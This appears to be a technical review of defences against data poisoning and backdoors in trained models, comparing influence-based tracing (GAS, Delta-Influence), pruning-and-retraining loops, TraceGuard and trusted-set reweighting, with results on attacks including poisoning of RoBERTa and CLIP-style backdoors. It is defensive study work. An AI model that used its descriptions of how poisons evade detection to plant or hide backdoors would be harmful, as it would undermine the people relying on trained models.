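The same division works on other estimators. For the influence function, Hammoudeh and Lowd replace gᵢ with gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ before multiplying by the inverse Hessian. In the four-point example, the inverse Hessian alone put A ahead of D by a factor of 1.17, and renormalising increases that factor to 3.4. An earlier method, RelatIF, also reduces the weight of training examples with high losses, but it applies only to influence functions and needs a lot of computation with the Hessian.

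In the test with the zeros, renormalising improved every estimator's area under the precision-recall curve, by up to 25 times. The top five examples were then consistently zeros, and GAS was the best method by a wide margin. The test was meant to be unrealistically easy: handwritten digits look nothing like frogs or airplanes, whereas a clean-label poison looks like an ordinary member of its class. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the uncorrected scores than for GAS.

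### What the cosine gives up

Gradient length affects influence, so the cosine, which ignores length, gives the wrong order for the effects of single training steps on A and D in the four-point example. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that examples with large gradients move the model a great deal, but object that such examples tend to affect many predictions, while a poison mainly affects its target. A defender looking for poisons can accept a less accurate forecast of each step's effect in return for a ranking that favours examples with this narrow effect.

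The case for the cosine also depends on whether the examples it ranks highly affect the prediction or only look odd. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on clean data. They trained ResNet-9 networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart after pre-training on the other eight, and chose test images that these networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. For each image, they removed the training examples that a given method ranked highest, trained 20 new networks and counted how often these got the image wrong. Removing the examples picked by a better method should take away more of the support for the correct label and so cause more errors.

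Averaged over five pairs of classes, removing examples by their renormalised scores caused at least as many errors as removing them by their original scores, at every fraction removed. All the methods beat random removal. The renormalised influence function stopped improving after about 10% of the data had been removed, while GAS continued to improve. The experiment is relevant to pruning because it tests the removal of whole groups of examples, and single gradients are a poor guide to how groups behave.

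### Renormalising layer by layer

A cosine over the whole network can still give too much weight to a few parameters. In a backdoor attack on ResNet-9, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first convolutional layer and the final layer held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. They estimated that parameters in these two layers counted, on average, more than 2,000 times as much as parameters elsewhere. The trigger affected which of the two layers dominated. If a poison acts mainly through one of the middle layers, ordinary GAS may miss it.

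The layer-by-layer variant, GAS-L, divides each layer's part of the gradient by its own length. For a network with M layers, writing g^(m) for the part of a gradient that belongs to layer m,

$$\text{GAS-L}(z_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\big\langle g_*^{(m)}(\theta_j),\,g_i^{(m)}(\theta_j)\big\rangle}{\lVert g_*^{(m)}(\theta_j)\rVert\,\lVert g_i^{(m)}(\theta_j)\rVert}$$

Every layer now counts equally, whatever its size. This prevents any one layer from dominating, but it also gives full weight to layers that have nothing to do with the attack, so neither variant is likely to be better in every case.

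### Results on four attacks

In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the estimators on four published attacks, giving the estimators a known target each time. Two were backdoor attacks. In the speech attack, a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes a small network classify a spoken digit as the next one up. In the image attack, the trigger is one changed pixel, four changed pixels or faint noise over the whole picture, and the networks distinguish only two classes.

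The other two were targeted poisoning attacks. The text attack adds 50 poisons to 67,349 labelled phrases from film reviews so that RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudges the sentiment of one chosen review. The image attack is the convex-polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues, run with 50 poisons among 25,000 images on a network pre-trained on other classes.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the digits, triggers or reviews. The last row covers only one pair of classes, where the attacker wants birds classified as dogs.

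| Attack | GAS | GAS-L | TracInCP | TracIn | Influence function | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.70 | about 0.01 |
| Image backdoor | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Text poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
| Convex polytope, bird to dog | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

The gain is largest for text, where TracInCP scored between 0.009 and 0.63 depending on the review, while GAS never scored below 0.98. The hardest image backdoor changed a single pixel in images of aeroplanes to get them classified as birds. GAS scored 0.74 on it and GAS-L 0.81, compared with 0.39 for TracInCP.

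These results partly contradict the explanation for why TracInCP should beat the influence function. On the speech backdoor, the influence function did slightly better on average even though it uses only the final parameters, so the low-loss penalty doesn't account for every difference between the methods. The penalty still explains why renormalising helped the influence function on all four attacks, generally by a factor of about ten.

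*Simple, Attack-Agnostic Defense Against Targeted Training Set Attacks Using Cosine Similarity* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method and gives a simpler reason for dropping gradient length. On both convex-polytope poisons and the speech backdoor, an example's gradient length was a poor guide to whether it was a poison. The 2022 measurements show the same, and on the speech data some clean examples had longer gradients than any poison. Because length doesn't separate poisons from clean examples, including it adds noise to the ranking at best.

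For the convex-polytope attack, a single checkpoint was sometimes enough. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as birds, GAS computed only at the pre-trained network's starting parameters reached 0.847, compared with 0.848 for the full series of checkpoints. On the bird-to-dog attack, it reached 0.77, compared with 0.89. The attacker knew the pre-trained parameters and had crafted the poisons around the target's features, which may be why the alignment was visible before fine-tuning began.

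The nearest-neighbour filter of Peri and colleagues scored only 0.08 on the bird-to-dog attack, although it had removed nearly all the feature-collision poisons in their own test. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the filter gives a yes-or-no decision, which Hammoudeh and Lowd had to convert into a ranking by counting how far each example's label fell behind the most common label among its neighbours. Hammoudeh and Lowd's task was also harder, because Peri and colleagues had pre-trained their network on a large set of clean images of the same kind.

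The main gap in this evidence is that the four attacks don't include gradient matching. Gradient matching aligns only the sum of the poison gradients with the target's gradient, while GAS scores poisons one at a time, so it could miss some of them. How often this happens needs to be tested, since it can't be inferred from good results on convex-polytope poisons.

*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that influence separates backdoor poisons from clean data better than features do. The paper describes each training example by its influence on the model's parameters, then looks for two groups. Across eight attacks, a standard measure of how distinctly the groups separate was 122% higher on average than in feature space. The method doesn't start from a known target, so it can be used to look for a backdoor before anyone has observed an error,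 but for the same reason it doesn't show which examples caused a particular error.

### Δ-Influence: changing the target

Clean examples can rank highly not only because their gradients are long, but also because they point the same way as the target's, for instance when an example shares a background or a shape with the target. Renormalising won't lower the scores of these aligned examples, since it affects only the gradient's length.

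Li, Li and colleagues expect a poison's influence to depend on a specific link between the poison and the target. *Delta-Influence* (2026), the journal version of their 2024 paper, describes an attempt to break that link by altering the target. The defender makes several copies of the target, each with a changed label and a distorted image, and recomputes every training example's influence score for each copy. If an example pushed the model towards the error through the attack, its score should drop sharply, which Li and colleagues call influence collapse. A clean example's score should change much less.

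Write s(zᵢ; x, y) for the influence of training example zᵢ on a test input x with label y. For the altered copy number k, with image x̃ₖ and label ỹₖ, the change in the score is

$$\Delta_k(z_i)=s(z_i;\tilde x_k,\tilde y_k)-s(z_i;x^*,y')$$

The method flags zᵢ as a poison if this change is strongly negative for nearly all the copies. It requires nearly all of them because any single distortion may happen to lower a clean example's score, but allows a few exceptions because a distortion may also leave the link to a poison intact.

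A drop in score indicates a poison only if positive scores mean "towards the error", as they do here. The influence function printed in *Delta-Influence* (2024) has a minus sign, so poisons would start with negative scores and rise towards zero, yet the method identifies poisons by a drop. Before relying on an implementation, users can test it on a few poisons they have made themselves to see which way the scores move.

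Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence, which starts from one affected test image, on three datasets and against three attacks on image classifiers, including gradient matching. They report that EK-FAC and TRAK, used without altered copies, often failed to trace the error to the responsible poisons. Compared with five detection methods and combined with five ways of making a model forget data, Δ-Influence removed the attack best in every setting. However, this result describes the repaired model, and a method can repair a model without ranking every poison highly, particularly if a few poisons cause most of the damage.

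### The altered target in the four-point example

The four-point example is small enough to show why several copies help. Keep the wrong label and the weights (0, 0), and distort the target (1, 1) by setting one of its two values to zero. This is roughly what blanking out half an image would do. The plain dot products become:

| Example | Original target (1, 1) | First value blanked (0, 1) | Second value blanked (1, 0) |
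|---|---|---|---|
| A (poison) | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| B (clean) | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| C (clean) | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| D (clean) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |

Only A's score falls both times, because A resembles the whole target and any damage to the target weakens the match. D had supported the error entirely through the target's first value, so its score drops when that value disappears and rises when the second value disappears. With a single distortion, the defender could have flagged D or B by mistake.

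Changing the target's label doesn't help in this example. In a two-class model, the target's gradients under the two labels point in opposite directions, so changing only the label lowers every positive score in proportion to its original value. The examples with the highest scores therefore fall the most, and D again ranks above A. Blanking a value as well doesn't help, because D's score then falls in both cases.

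With more classes the relation is looser, because the defender can choose among several other labels and training examples with those labels also respond. But many clean examples of the wrongly predicted class may lose influence when the target's label changes, because they no longer share a label with it. The defender must therefore rely at least partly on distorting the image to tell these examples from the poisons.

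### Could the two corrections work together?

GAS changes how training examples are scored, while Δ-Influence changes the target, and they correct different mistakes. Under the dot product, a clean image with a high loss and a nearly perpendicular gradient can outrank a poison, and GAS lowers its rank. A clean image that shares a general feature with the target may still have a high cosine, but Δ-Influence can rule it out as a poison if its score stays high when the target is distorted.

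Because the influence function is linear in the target's gradient, the change in the score is itself a kind of influence score. Write g̃ₖ for the gradient of the altered copy's loss. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the change equals

$$\Delta_k(z_i)=(\tilde g_k-g_*)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

The score here uses the full length of the training gradient gᵢ, so the low-loss penalty remains. If the final model has learned a poison almost perfectly, gᵢ is tiny and the score can drop only slightly, even if the alteration breaks the link completely. A fixed threshold for a "strong" drop might then miss the poison, while a clean example with a high loss could pass the threshold by chance. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this did not make the method fail in their experiments, but other attacks could produce poisons with lower losses.

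Replacing gᵢ with gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ in this formula would combine the two methods with almost no extra effort. If the threshold were zero, the combination would flag the same examples as before, because dividing by a positive number can't turn a drop into a rise. Any benefit would have to come from comparing the sizes of the drops more fairly. Li and colleagues did not include GAS in their comparison of detection methods, and there seems to be no published test of the combination, so it is unknown whether it would find more poisons than either method alone.

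## How many examples must be removed, and does retraining undo the attack?

Influence scores rank the training examples, but the defender must still decide how many to delete. They can choose the number in advance, delete every example above a certain score, or delete a few at a time and retrain until the error disappears.

### Fixed numbers and thresholds

The simplest rule is to delete a fixed number of examples, but this requires guessing how many poisons there are. The convex-polytope attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested used 50 poisons, while gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned uses 500. Always deleting the top 500 examples would remove at least 450 clean images in the first case, while always deleting the top 50 would leave at least 450 poisons in the second.

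Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, showed that removing a fixed share of the data can leave attacks effective. TraceGuard filters training sets of images paired with text before training, without using influence scores to choose deletions or starting from a known error. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as similar images with very different captions, and bases the amount it removes on how strongly several rankings agree. When Li, Xiao and colleagues removed a fixed 5% instead, five attacks still succeeded between 58.86% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method. In one of these attacks, when poisons made up 20% of the data, the success rate was 97.6% after removing 5% and 4% with the full method.

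The number of deletions doesn't explain all of this difference, because the full method also revises which examples it selects. Against MP-Nav, one of the five attacks, the full method removed every poisoned example and only 4.45% of the clean ones. A fixed budget of about that size might have been enough if the right examples had been selected.

With a score threshold, the number of examples removed depends on how many stand out. In Δ-Influence, the defender deletes every example whose influence falls by more than a set amount for nearly all the altered copies of the target, then retrains once. Li and colleagues tuned this amount and the number of exceptions allowed on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms, which seems to require some examples already known to be poisons. A defender facing an unknown attack may have no such examples, and a threshold from another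 case may not transfer, because the size of influence scores depends on the model, the data and the training settings.

### An anomaly score that the poisons can't distort

Hammoudeh and Lowd make thresholds comparable by measuring how far each influence score lies from the bulk of the scores. Write vᵢ for the influence score of example i on the target. Its anomaly score is

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\operatorname{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

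where Q measures the spread of the scores. The more familiar version of this formula uses the mean and the standard deviation, but a single extreme value can shift both by any amount. The poisons are exactly such values, so they would inflate the yardstick used to detect them. The median and Q stay bounded as long as fewer than about half the values are extreme.

To compute Q, the defender takes the distance between every pair of scores, sorts the distances and picks one about a quarter of the way up the list:

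$$Q(v)=2.2219\;\big\{|v_i-v_l| : i<l\big\}_{(r)},\qquad r=\binom{\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1}{2}$$

The subscript (r) means the r-th smallest distance, and n is the number of scores. The constant makes Q equal to the standard deviation when a large set of scores follows a normal distribution. Q is robust to the poisons because they are a minority, so most of the short distances are between clean examples. The median absolute deviation is a better-known robust measure, but it relies on the assumption that scores spread equally in both directions, and poisons lie only at the upper end. Q does not need that assumption and is also more precise on normally distributed data.

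Suppose eight clean examples have the scores −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two poisons score 20 and 22. The median is 0.5. The ten scores form 45 pairs, and r is 15. The fifteenth-smallest distance between paired scores is 3, so Q is about 6.67. The table compares the two kinds of anomaly score for these poisons and for two other poisons with scores ten times as high.

| Influence scores of the two poisons | Anomaly scores from mean and standard deviation | Anomaly scores from median and Q |
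|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 | 1.8 and 2.1 | 2.9 and 3.2 |
| 200 and 220 | 1.9 and 2.1 | 29.9 and 32.9 |

When the poisons' influence grows tenfold, anomaly scores based on the mean and standard deviation hardly make them stand out more, because the standard deviation grows too. Scores based on the median and Q rise about tenfold for the poisons, while the highest score for a clean example stays below 0.4.

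### The removal loop

The third stopping rule is to stop removing examples once the model no longer gives the target the wrong label. Until then, Hammoudeh and Lowd repeatedly compute influence scores, convert them to anomaly scores, delete every training example at or above a cutoff, and retrain from the original starting parameters. They recompute the scores each time because a model trained on different data may rely on different examples.

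The cutoff starts high and falls over time. In round l, counting from zero, it is

$$\zeta_l=\zeta_0-\psi\left\lfloor\frac{l}{s}\right\rfloor$$

where ζ₀ is the starting cutoff, ψ is the size of each reduction and s is the number of rounds between reductions. For the convex-polytope attack, the cutoff started at 3 and fell by 0.25 every round. For the text attack, it started at 4 and fell by 0.5 every round. The two backdoor attacks started at 3 (speech) and 2 (images), with a reduction of 0.25 every four rounds. A high cutoff and slow reductions spare clean data but can require more rounds of retraining.

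In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd ran the loop on the four attacks they had used to compare influence scores, each time with one randomly chosen target. The table gives averages over the digits, triggers, reviews or pairs of classes. For the two backdoor attacks, the last column gives the attack success rate across targets before and after running the loop with GAS on one target.

| Attack | Poisons removed with GAS | Poisons removed with GAS-L | Clean examples removed with GAS | Success across targets |
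|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 98.1% | 0.07% | 100% to 4.7% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 92.3% | 0.50% | 90.5% to 11.9% |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.02% | only one target |
| Convex polytope | 65.1% | 58.6% | 0.02% | only one target |

The loop removed few clean examples even when it left many poisons. Against the convex-polytope attack, it deleted an average of about 33 of the 50 poisons and about five of nearly 25,000 clean images. The share of poisons removed varied widely between classes. When the attacker wanted deer classified as frogs, the loop removed 88.9% of the poisons before the target's label changed, but when the attacker wanted frogs classified as deer, it removed 36%, leaving about 32 poisons in the data.

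A poor ranking is unlikely to explain the low share, because GAS ranked the frog-to-deer poisons almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.96. The loop probably stopped early because the attack was easy to disrupt, since it had succeeded in only 60% of trials before any examples were removed. Recall after the loop therefore depends on when the label changes and on how well the score finds poisons.

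### Why the 0% on the analysed target proves little

After the loop, the attack success rate on the analysed target was 0% for all four attacks. The stopping rule guarantees this result, because the loop ends only when the model no longer gives the target the attacker's label. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the success as tautological. A loop that deleted random examples would also report 0% if it ran until the label changed, though it might delete most of the training set first.

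The loop could stop while the model still misclassifies the target. With more than two classes, the prediction could move from the attacker's label to another wrong one.

The backdoor attacks are a real test because the same poisons affect many inputs, and the loop used only one of those inputs. Success on the speech backdoor fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L. On the image backdoor, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L, and GAS-L had also removed more of the poisons. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, because the models misclassified about 2% of clean recordings and 4% of clean images before the loop ran.

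Li and colleagues found the same transfer on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned. Starting from one misclassified image, Δ-Influence found every poison in a backdoor attack triggered by a small patch. After retraining, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of poisoned test images. Starting from ten misclassified images and combining the results raised the share of flagged examples that were poisons from 49.0% to 67.2%. A defender with several errors from the same backdoor can therefore delete fewer clean examples. They can also hold some of the errors out of the analysis to test the retrained model.

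The defender has no such test set for a targeted poisoning attack on a single input, but can retrain several times on the pruned data with different random seeds and count how often the wrong label returns. Repeating the retraining is particularly important when many poisons remain, as in the frog-to-deer attack, because they could still cause the error with another seed even if one retraining succeeds.

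### When nobody attacked

Every prediction, including an ordinary mistake by a model trained on clean data, has some training examples that influenced it most. Running the loop on such a mistake will delete clean examples that supported the wrong label and may well change the prediction. This would look like a successful defence even though there was no attack.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's removal experiment on clean data shows that deleting training examples can change a prediction even when none of them are poisoned. The experiment turned mostly correct predictions into errors, while a defender wants the reverse, but both work because removing support for a label makes that label less likely. A changed prediction therefore shows that the deleted examples may have mattered, but not that anybody planted them.

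Retraining alone can also change a prediction. Suppose a model trained on the full data gets a difficult image wrong in 90% of training runs, and that the deletions have no effect. The chance that at least one of five retrained models gets it right is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and with ten retrainings it is about 65%. Because the loop stops at the first change, each extra round makes it more likely to stop by chance. Retraining can also seem to undo an unreliable attack. Some of Xu and colleagues' attacks succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials, so retraining on all the data, poisons included, would usually have seemed to undo them.

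The defender can check for this by training several models on the unpruned data and several more after deleting the same number of examples at random. If the wrong label disappears about as often in these models as it does after influence-based pruning, its disappearance after pruning is not evidence that the pruned examples caused the error.

### Using the upper tail to tell the cases apart

The distribution of scores gives the defender evidence that doesn't depend on whether the label changes. An attacker who can insert only a few examples needs them to have an unusually strong combined effect on the target, so their scores should form a separate group at the upper end of the distribution. Hammoudeh and Lowd found such a group when they plotted the GAS scores for targets in the convex-polytope and speech attacks. The scores for non-target inputs were close to normally distributed, with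 no such group.

The defense measures how heavy the upper tail of the anomaly scores is by the κ-th largest score, with κ set to 10 for three of the attacks and 2 for the convex-polytope attack. A single example with an unusually high score is therefore not enough to make the tail count as heavy. If 5,000 anomaly scores followed a standard normal distribution, about seven would exceed 3 and the tenth largest would be about 2.9. If an attack added 50 poisons that mostly scored above 5, the tenth largest would also be above 5. An attack with fewer than κ poisons is much harder to detect this way.

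Even for clean predictions, the distribution of influence values can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and how heavy they usually are varies with the model and dataset. The defender therefore compares the suspected target with other test inputs instead of using one fixed cutoff. With several classes, the comparison generally works better if the defender computes the median and Q only from training examples with the target's predicted label, and compares the target with test inputs that have the same predicted label.

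Hammoudeh and Lowd tested whether tail weight could find a target hidden among other inputs. In the text attack, each target review was mixed with 125 non-target reviews, and GAS ranked six of the eight targets first in every trial. Targets were harder to find in the convex-polytope attack, where each was mixed with 450 other images. The score for that attack was one divided by the target's rank, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. GAS averaged between 0.72 and 0.90 depending on the pair of classes, while GAS-L averaged between 0.33 and 0.62. Sorting the images by the model's confidence, in either direction, gave averages of at most 0.015.

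These results show that targets stand out from non-targets in general, but the defender needs to know whether a particular error stands out from ordinary errors. An innocent error can also have a heavy tail if only a few training examples are responsible for it. Nobody had attacked Koh and Liang's hospital data, yet four children in the training set had by far the most influence on the prediction for the misclassified child. The tail test might well have flagged this error with κ at 2. It might not have with κ at 10, because only three of the four children pushed the prediction towards the wrong label.

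A heavy tail therefore means that a small group of examples is responsible for the error. The defender still needs to inspect the group to decide whether it consists of poisons, labelling mistakes or rare but genuine cases. Inspection matters most for rare cases, because deleting them could remove the only examples from which the model can learn about similar people or objects.

A light tail is a reason to stop before deleting many examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the loop may remove and having a person investigate when it reaches the limit, which also protects against attackers who try to provoke excessive removal. In their clean-data experiment, removing examples by GAS score had an effect that kept growing beyond 10% of the training set, which suggests that support for ordinary predictions is often spread over many examples. Undoing the four attacks required far fewer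 deletions.

### Must every poison go?

The convex-polytope results suggest that an attack can fail while many of its poisons are still in the training set. Li and colleagues tested this directly for Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack. They retrained a ResNet-18 without the examples Δ-Influence had flagged. They then put the flagged examples back, removed all the poisons the method had missed, and retrained again. The table's clean-image counts are calculated from the method's reported precision.

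| Dataset | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the 19.4% that the method flagged | about 2,800 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | the other 80.6% | none | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | the 62.4% that the method flagged | about 3,600 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | the other 37.6% | none | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, about 97 of the 500 poisons were enough to keep the attack at full strength, but the other 403 could not sustain it after the flagged examples were removed. The number of poisons alone can't explain this, because the larger group failed. The result fits an attack that aligns only the sum of the poison gradients with the target's gradient.

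The comparison is not quite fair, because removing the flagged examples also removed thousands of clean images, while removing the other poisons removed none. Some of those clean images had high influence on the error, so deleting them may have helped correct it. Heavy deletion is not sufficient by itself, though. When Li and colleagues tried and failed to trace influence from a known poison on CIFAR-10, they removed 8.4% of the poisons, and the model's clean accuracy fell slightly further than in the main experiment. But that run deleted different clean images, so it doesn't settle the question. A better test would delete only the flagged poisons and keep every clean image.

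The results also come from only three random seeds, and a Witches' Brew attack has a single target. But the attack could still have succeeded after retraining, because Δ-Influence chooses its deletions beforehand and doesn't repeat the process until the label changes, which is how the removal loop guarantees its 0%.

Other attacks persist unless more of the poisons are removed. The frequency trigger is a backdoor that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and Li and colleagues report that retraining removes it only if nearly all the poisons are gone. Retraining worked after pruning with Δ-Influence because the method had found 100% of the poisons on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The patch trigger is an intermediate case. Li and colleagues found that retraining could remove it even when some poisons were missed, but they also cite earlier work in which deleting a random half of the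 poisons failed. Random deletion may leave enough effective poisons for the attack to work, while pruning by influence score should remove those first.

### Does it matter which examples go?

Li, Xiao and colleagues tested TraceGuard with some of the controls missing from the Witches' Brew comparison. TraceGuard doesn't select examples by influence, but the same controls would suit any pruning method. For three backdoor attacks on models that match images with text, they compared TraceGuard's deletions with deleting the same number of examples either at random or by a method based on similarity and density. They also removed all the poisons and nothing else, which shows the result that perfect detection could give. The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs.

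| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random examples, same number as TraceGuard | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Examples chosen by similarity and density, same number | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All poisons and no clean examples | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

TraceGuard stopped the attacks about as well as removing exactly the poisons did, while deleting the same number of other examples had little effect. The attacks therefore failed because of which examples were removed, not because the training set was smaller. The same comparison for the removal loop would show how much of its success comes from GAS and how much from repeated deletion and retraining.

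Li, Xiao and colleagues also compared TraceGuard's six features with a gradient-based influence estimate, which they used only for analysis. On BadCLIP, the best features had a rank correlation of up to 0.76 with the estimate. On the Text-Guided Backdoor, no correlation exceeded 0.26, yet removing the examples TraceGuard selected was almost as effective as removing every poisoned example. A method can therefore find a group of examples whose removal undoes an attack without reproducing the influence ranking of individual examples. The estimate used the gradient of only one layer of the trained model, so a fuller estimate might have correlated more strongly with the features.

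ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons only the text, shows how misleading a high recall can be. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of its poisons in the main comparison, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate set of single training runs, Li, Xiao and colleagues varied what they removed:

| Examples removed | ToxicTextCLIP success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.16% |
| Only the poisons that TraceGuard detected | 78.98% |
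| Everything that TraceGuard selected, including clean examples | 91.72% |
| Random clean examples, same number as TraceGuard | 94.42% |
| All poisons | 1.55% |

The small share of poisons that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack. Deleting clean examples may have strengthened the attack, since its success rate was higher in both runs that removed them. This could happen if the model had been learning the correct association from those examples. With only one run per row, the increase could also be chance.

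After TraceGuard removed examples, another attack, TokenSwap, succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison but only 6.27% in the separate runs. A defender who retrained once and saw only the lower figure would have been far too confident that the attack was gone.

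## How does pruning before retraining differ from reweighting during training?

Influence-based pruning begins after an error, when the model is already trained. Reweighting changes how much each example's loss counts while training is still going on, which might stop poisons from causing the error at all. One formula, a training loss with a weight on every example, covers both:

$$\theta(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,L(z_i;\theta)$$

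Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1. Pruning sets the weights of the flagged examples to 0, leaves the others at 1 and trains again. Dividing the summed loss by n instead of the number of remaining examples only rescales it, so the minimum doesn't move.

The influence function is, apart from its sign, the derivative of the target's wrong-label loss with respect to one of these weights:

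$$-\left.\frac{\partial L(x^*,y';\theta(w))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}=\frac1n\,g_*^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

A derivative describes a very small change in one weight, and a defender who prunes extrapolates from it all the way to zero.

Because training proceeds in steps, each example can also have a separate weight at every step t:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z_i\in B_t}w_{i,t}\,g_i(\theta_{t-1})$$

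To first order, a small increase in a training example's weight at one step lowers the target's wrong-label loss in proportion to the dot product of the example's loss gradient and the gradient of that wrong-label loss. TracIn adds up these effects over the steps. Pruning sets an example's weight to zero at every step, while a reweighting method can give the same example zero weight at one step and a large weight at the next.

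### Reweighting with a small trusted set

The simplest way to choose weights during training is by loss, but wrong labels and rare classes call for opposite rules. When some labels are wrong, low-loss examples deserve more weight because their labels are more likely to be correct, whereas when one class is rare, high-loss examples deserve more weight because they are more likely to belong to that class. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoid this choice by using a small trusted set, whose labels somebody has checked. They define the best weights as those that give the trained model the lowest loss on the trusted set.

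Finding those weights exactly would take a full training run for every set of weights tried. The method instead estimates them at each step:

1. The training program draws a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted examples. It gives each training example a provisional weight εᵢ and forms a trial update, θ̂(ε) = θ − α Σ εᵢgᵢ, where α is the learning rate. All the provisional weights are zero, so the trial update leaves the parameters where they are. Its purpose is to show how they would move if a weight rose.
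2. The program computes the loss on the trusted batch at θ̂ and differentiates it with respect to each εᵢ. The derivative is −α⟨g_v, gᵢ⟩, where g_v is the average gradient of the trusted examples.
3. Examples with a positive dot product would lower the trusted loss, and they receive weights proportional to it. Examples with a negative dot product receive zero, because negative weights tend to make training unstable.
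4. The program divides the weights by their sum:

$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\langle g_v,g_i\rangle)}{\sum_j\max(0,\langle g_v,g_j\rangle)}$$

5. It discards the trial update and takes the real training step with these weights. If no dot product in the batch is positive, all the weights are zero and the batch has no effect.

Reweighting resets the weights to zero at each training step, so no example keeps its weight. Ren and colleagues estimate that the method makes training take about three times as long. Each weight also accounts for the effect of only one step, so it doesn't reflect how that step will alter later ones.

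Reweighting uses the same dot product as the influence score, but with the trusted gradient g_v in place of the target's gradient g\*. Influence-based pruning uses the dot product to find the examples that caused a known error, while reweighting uses it to find the examples that help the model on trusted data, and the same example can do both.

The four-point example shows the difference. Suppose the trusted set consists of the inputs (3, −1) with label 1 and (1, 0) with label 0, and the model's weights are still (0, 0). The table gives the resulting training weights and how they change if the defender replaces the trusted input (1, 0) with the target (1, 1), whose true label is 0. The last column uses the target alone.

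| Example | Trusted set without the target | Target replaces (1, 0) | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poison) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| B (clean) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0 |
| C (clean) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D (clean) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0 |

Without the target, the mislabelled poison keeps a small positive weight because it pushes the model towards label 1, and the trusted example with that label has the longer gradient. Adding the target reduces the poison's weight to zero. D keeps a high weight in both cases, although the plain dot product with the target ranks it as the strongest contributor to the error. D also helps the model classify the trusted example with label 1, which pruning by influence score doesn't account for.

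C receives no weight at first, but it would regain its weight once the model had learned the trusted example with label 1, because the other trusted example would then dominate.

If the target were the only trusted data, training would use only C and couldn't learn label 1. So a defender who wants to use the target this way also needs other trusted data, and needs to know the target before training.

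### What the tests of reweighting found

Ren and colleagues tested reweighting in 2018 on wrong labels and rare classes, but not on poisoning. In one experiment, they changed 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random. Ordinary training reached 67.97% accuracy, and reweighting with 1,000 trusted images reached 86.92%. But assigning weights at random, without any trusted data, reached 86.06%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on knowing which examples were good. The random weights may have worked by making it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels.

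Using gradients to set the weights helped more when all the wrong labels were the same class. With 40% noise of this kind and ten trusted images per class, reweighting reached 86.73%, compared with 69.51% for random weights and 59.54% for ordinary training. A much simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the trusted images, came close at 85.19%.

The method gave a weight of zero to most of the mislabelled images that the network hadn't trained on. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) offers a theoretical account of this behaviour, which includes a stage of training where the weights of noisy examples stay at zero while the loss on clean examples converges. Mislabelled images are a favourable case for the method because training on them usually makes the model worse at classifying trusted images of the same kind.

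### Would clean-label poisons keep their weights?

A clean-label poison starts as an ordinary image with a correct label, so it may help the model on trusted data. Write gᵢ⁰ for the gradient of the original image and dᵢ for the change in gradient that the attacker's pixel alterations cause. The poison's dot product with the trusted gradient is then

$$\langle g_v,g_i\rangle=\langle g_v,g_i^0\rangle+\langle g_v,d_i\rangle$$

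The first term will often be positive, as it is for other useful images of the class. The second should be small if the attack barely affects ordinary inputs, as with gradient matching. If both hold, the poison would receive about the same weight as the original image.

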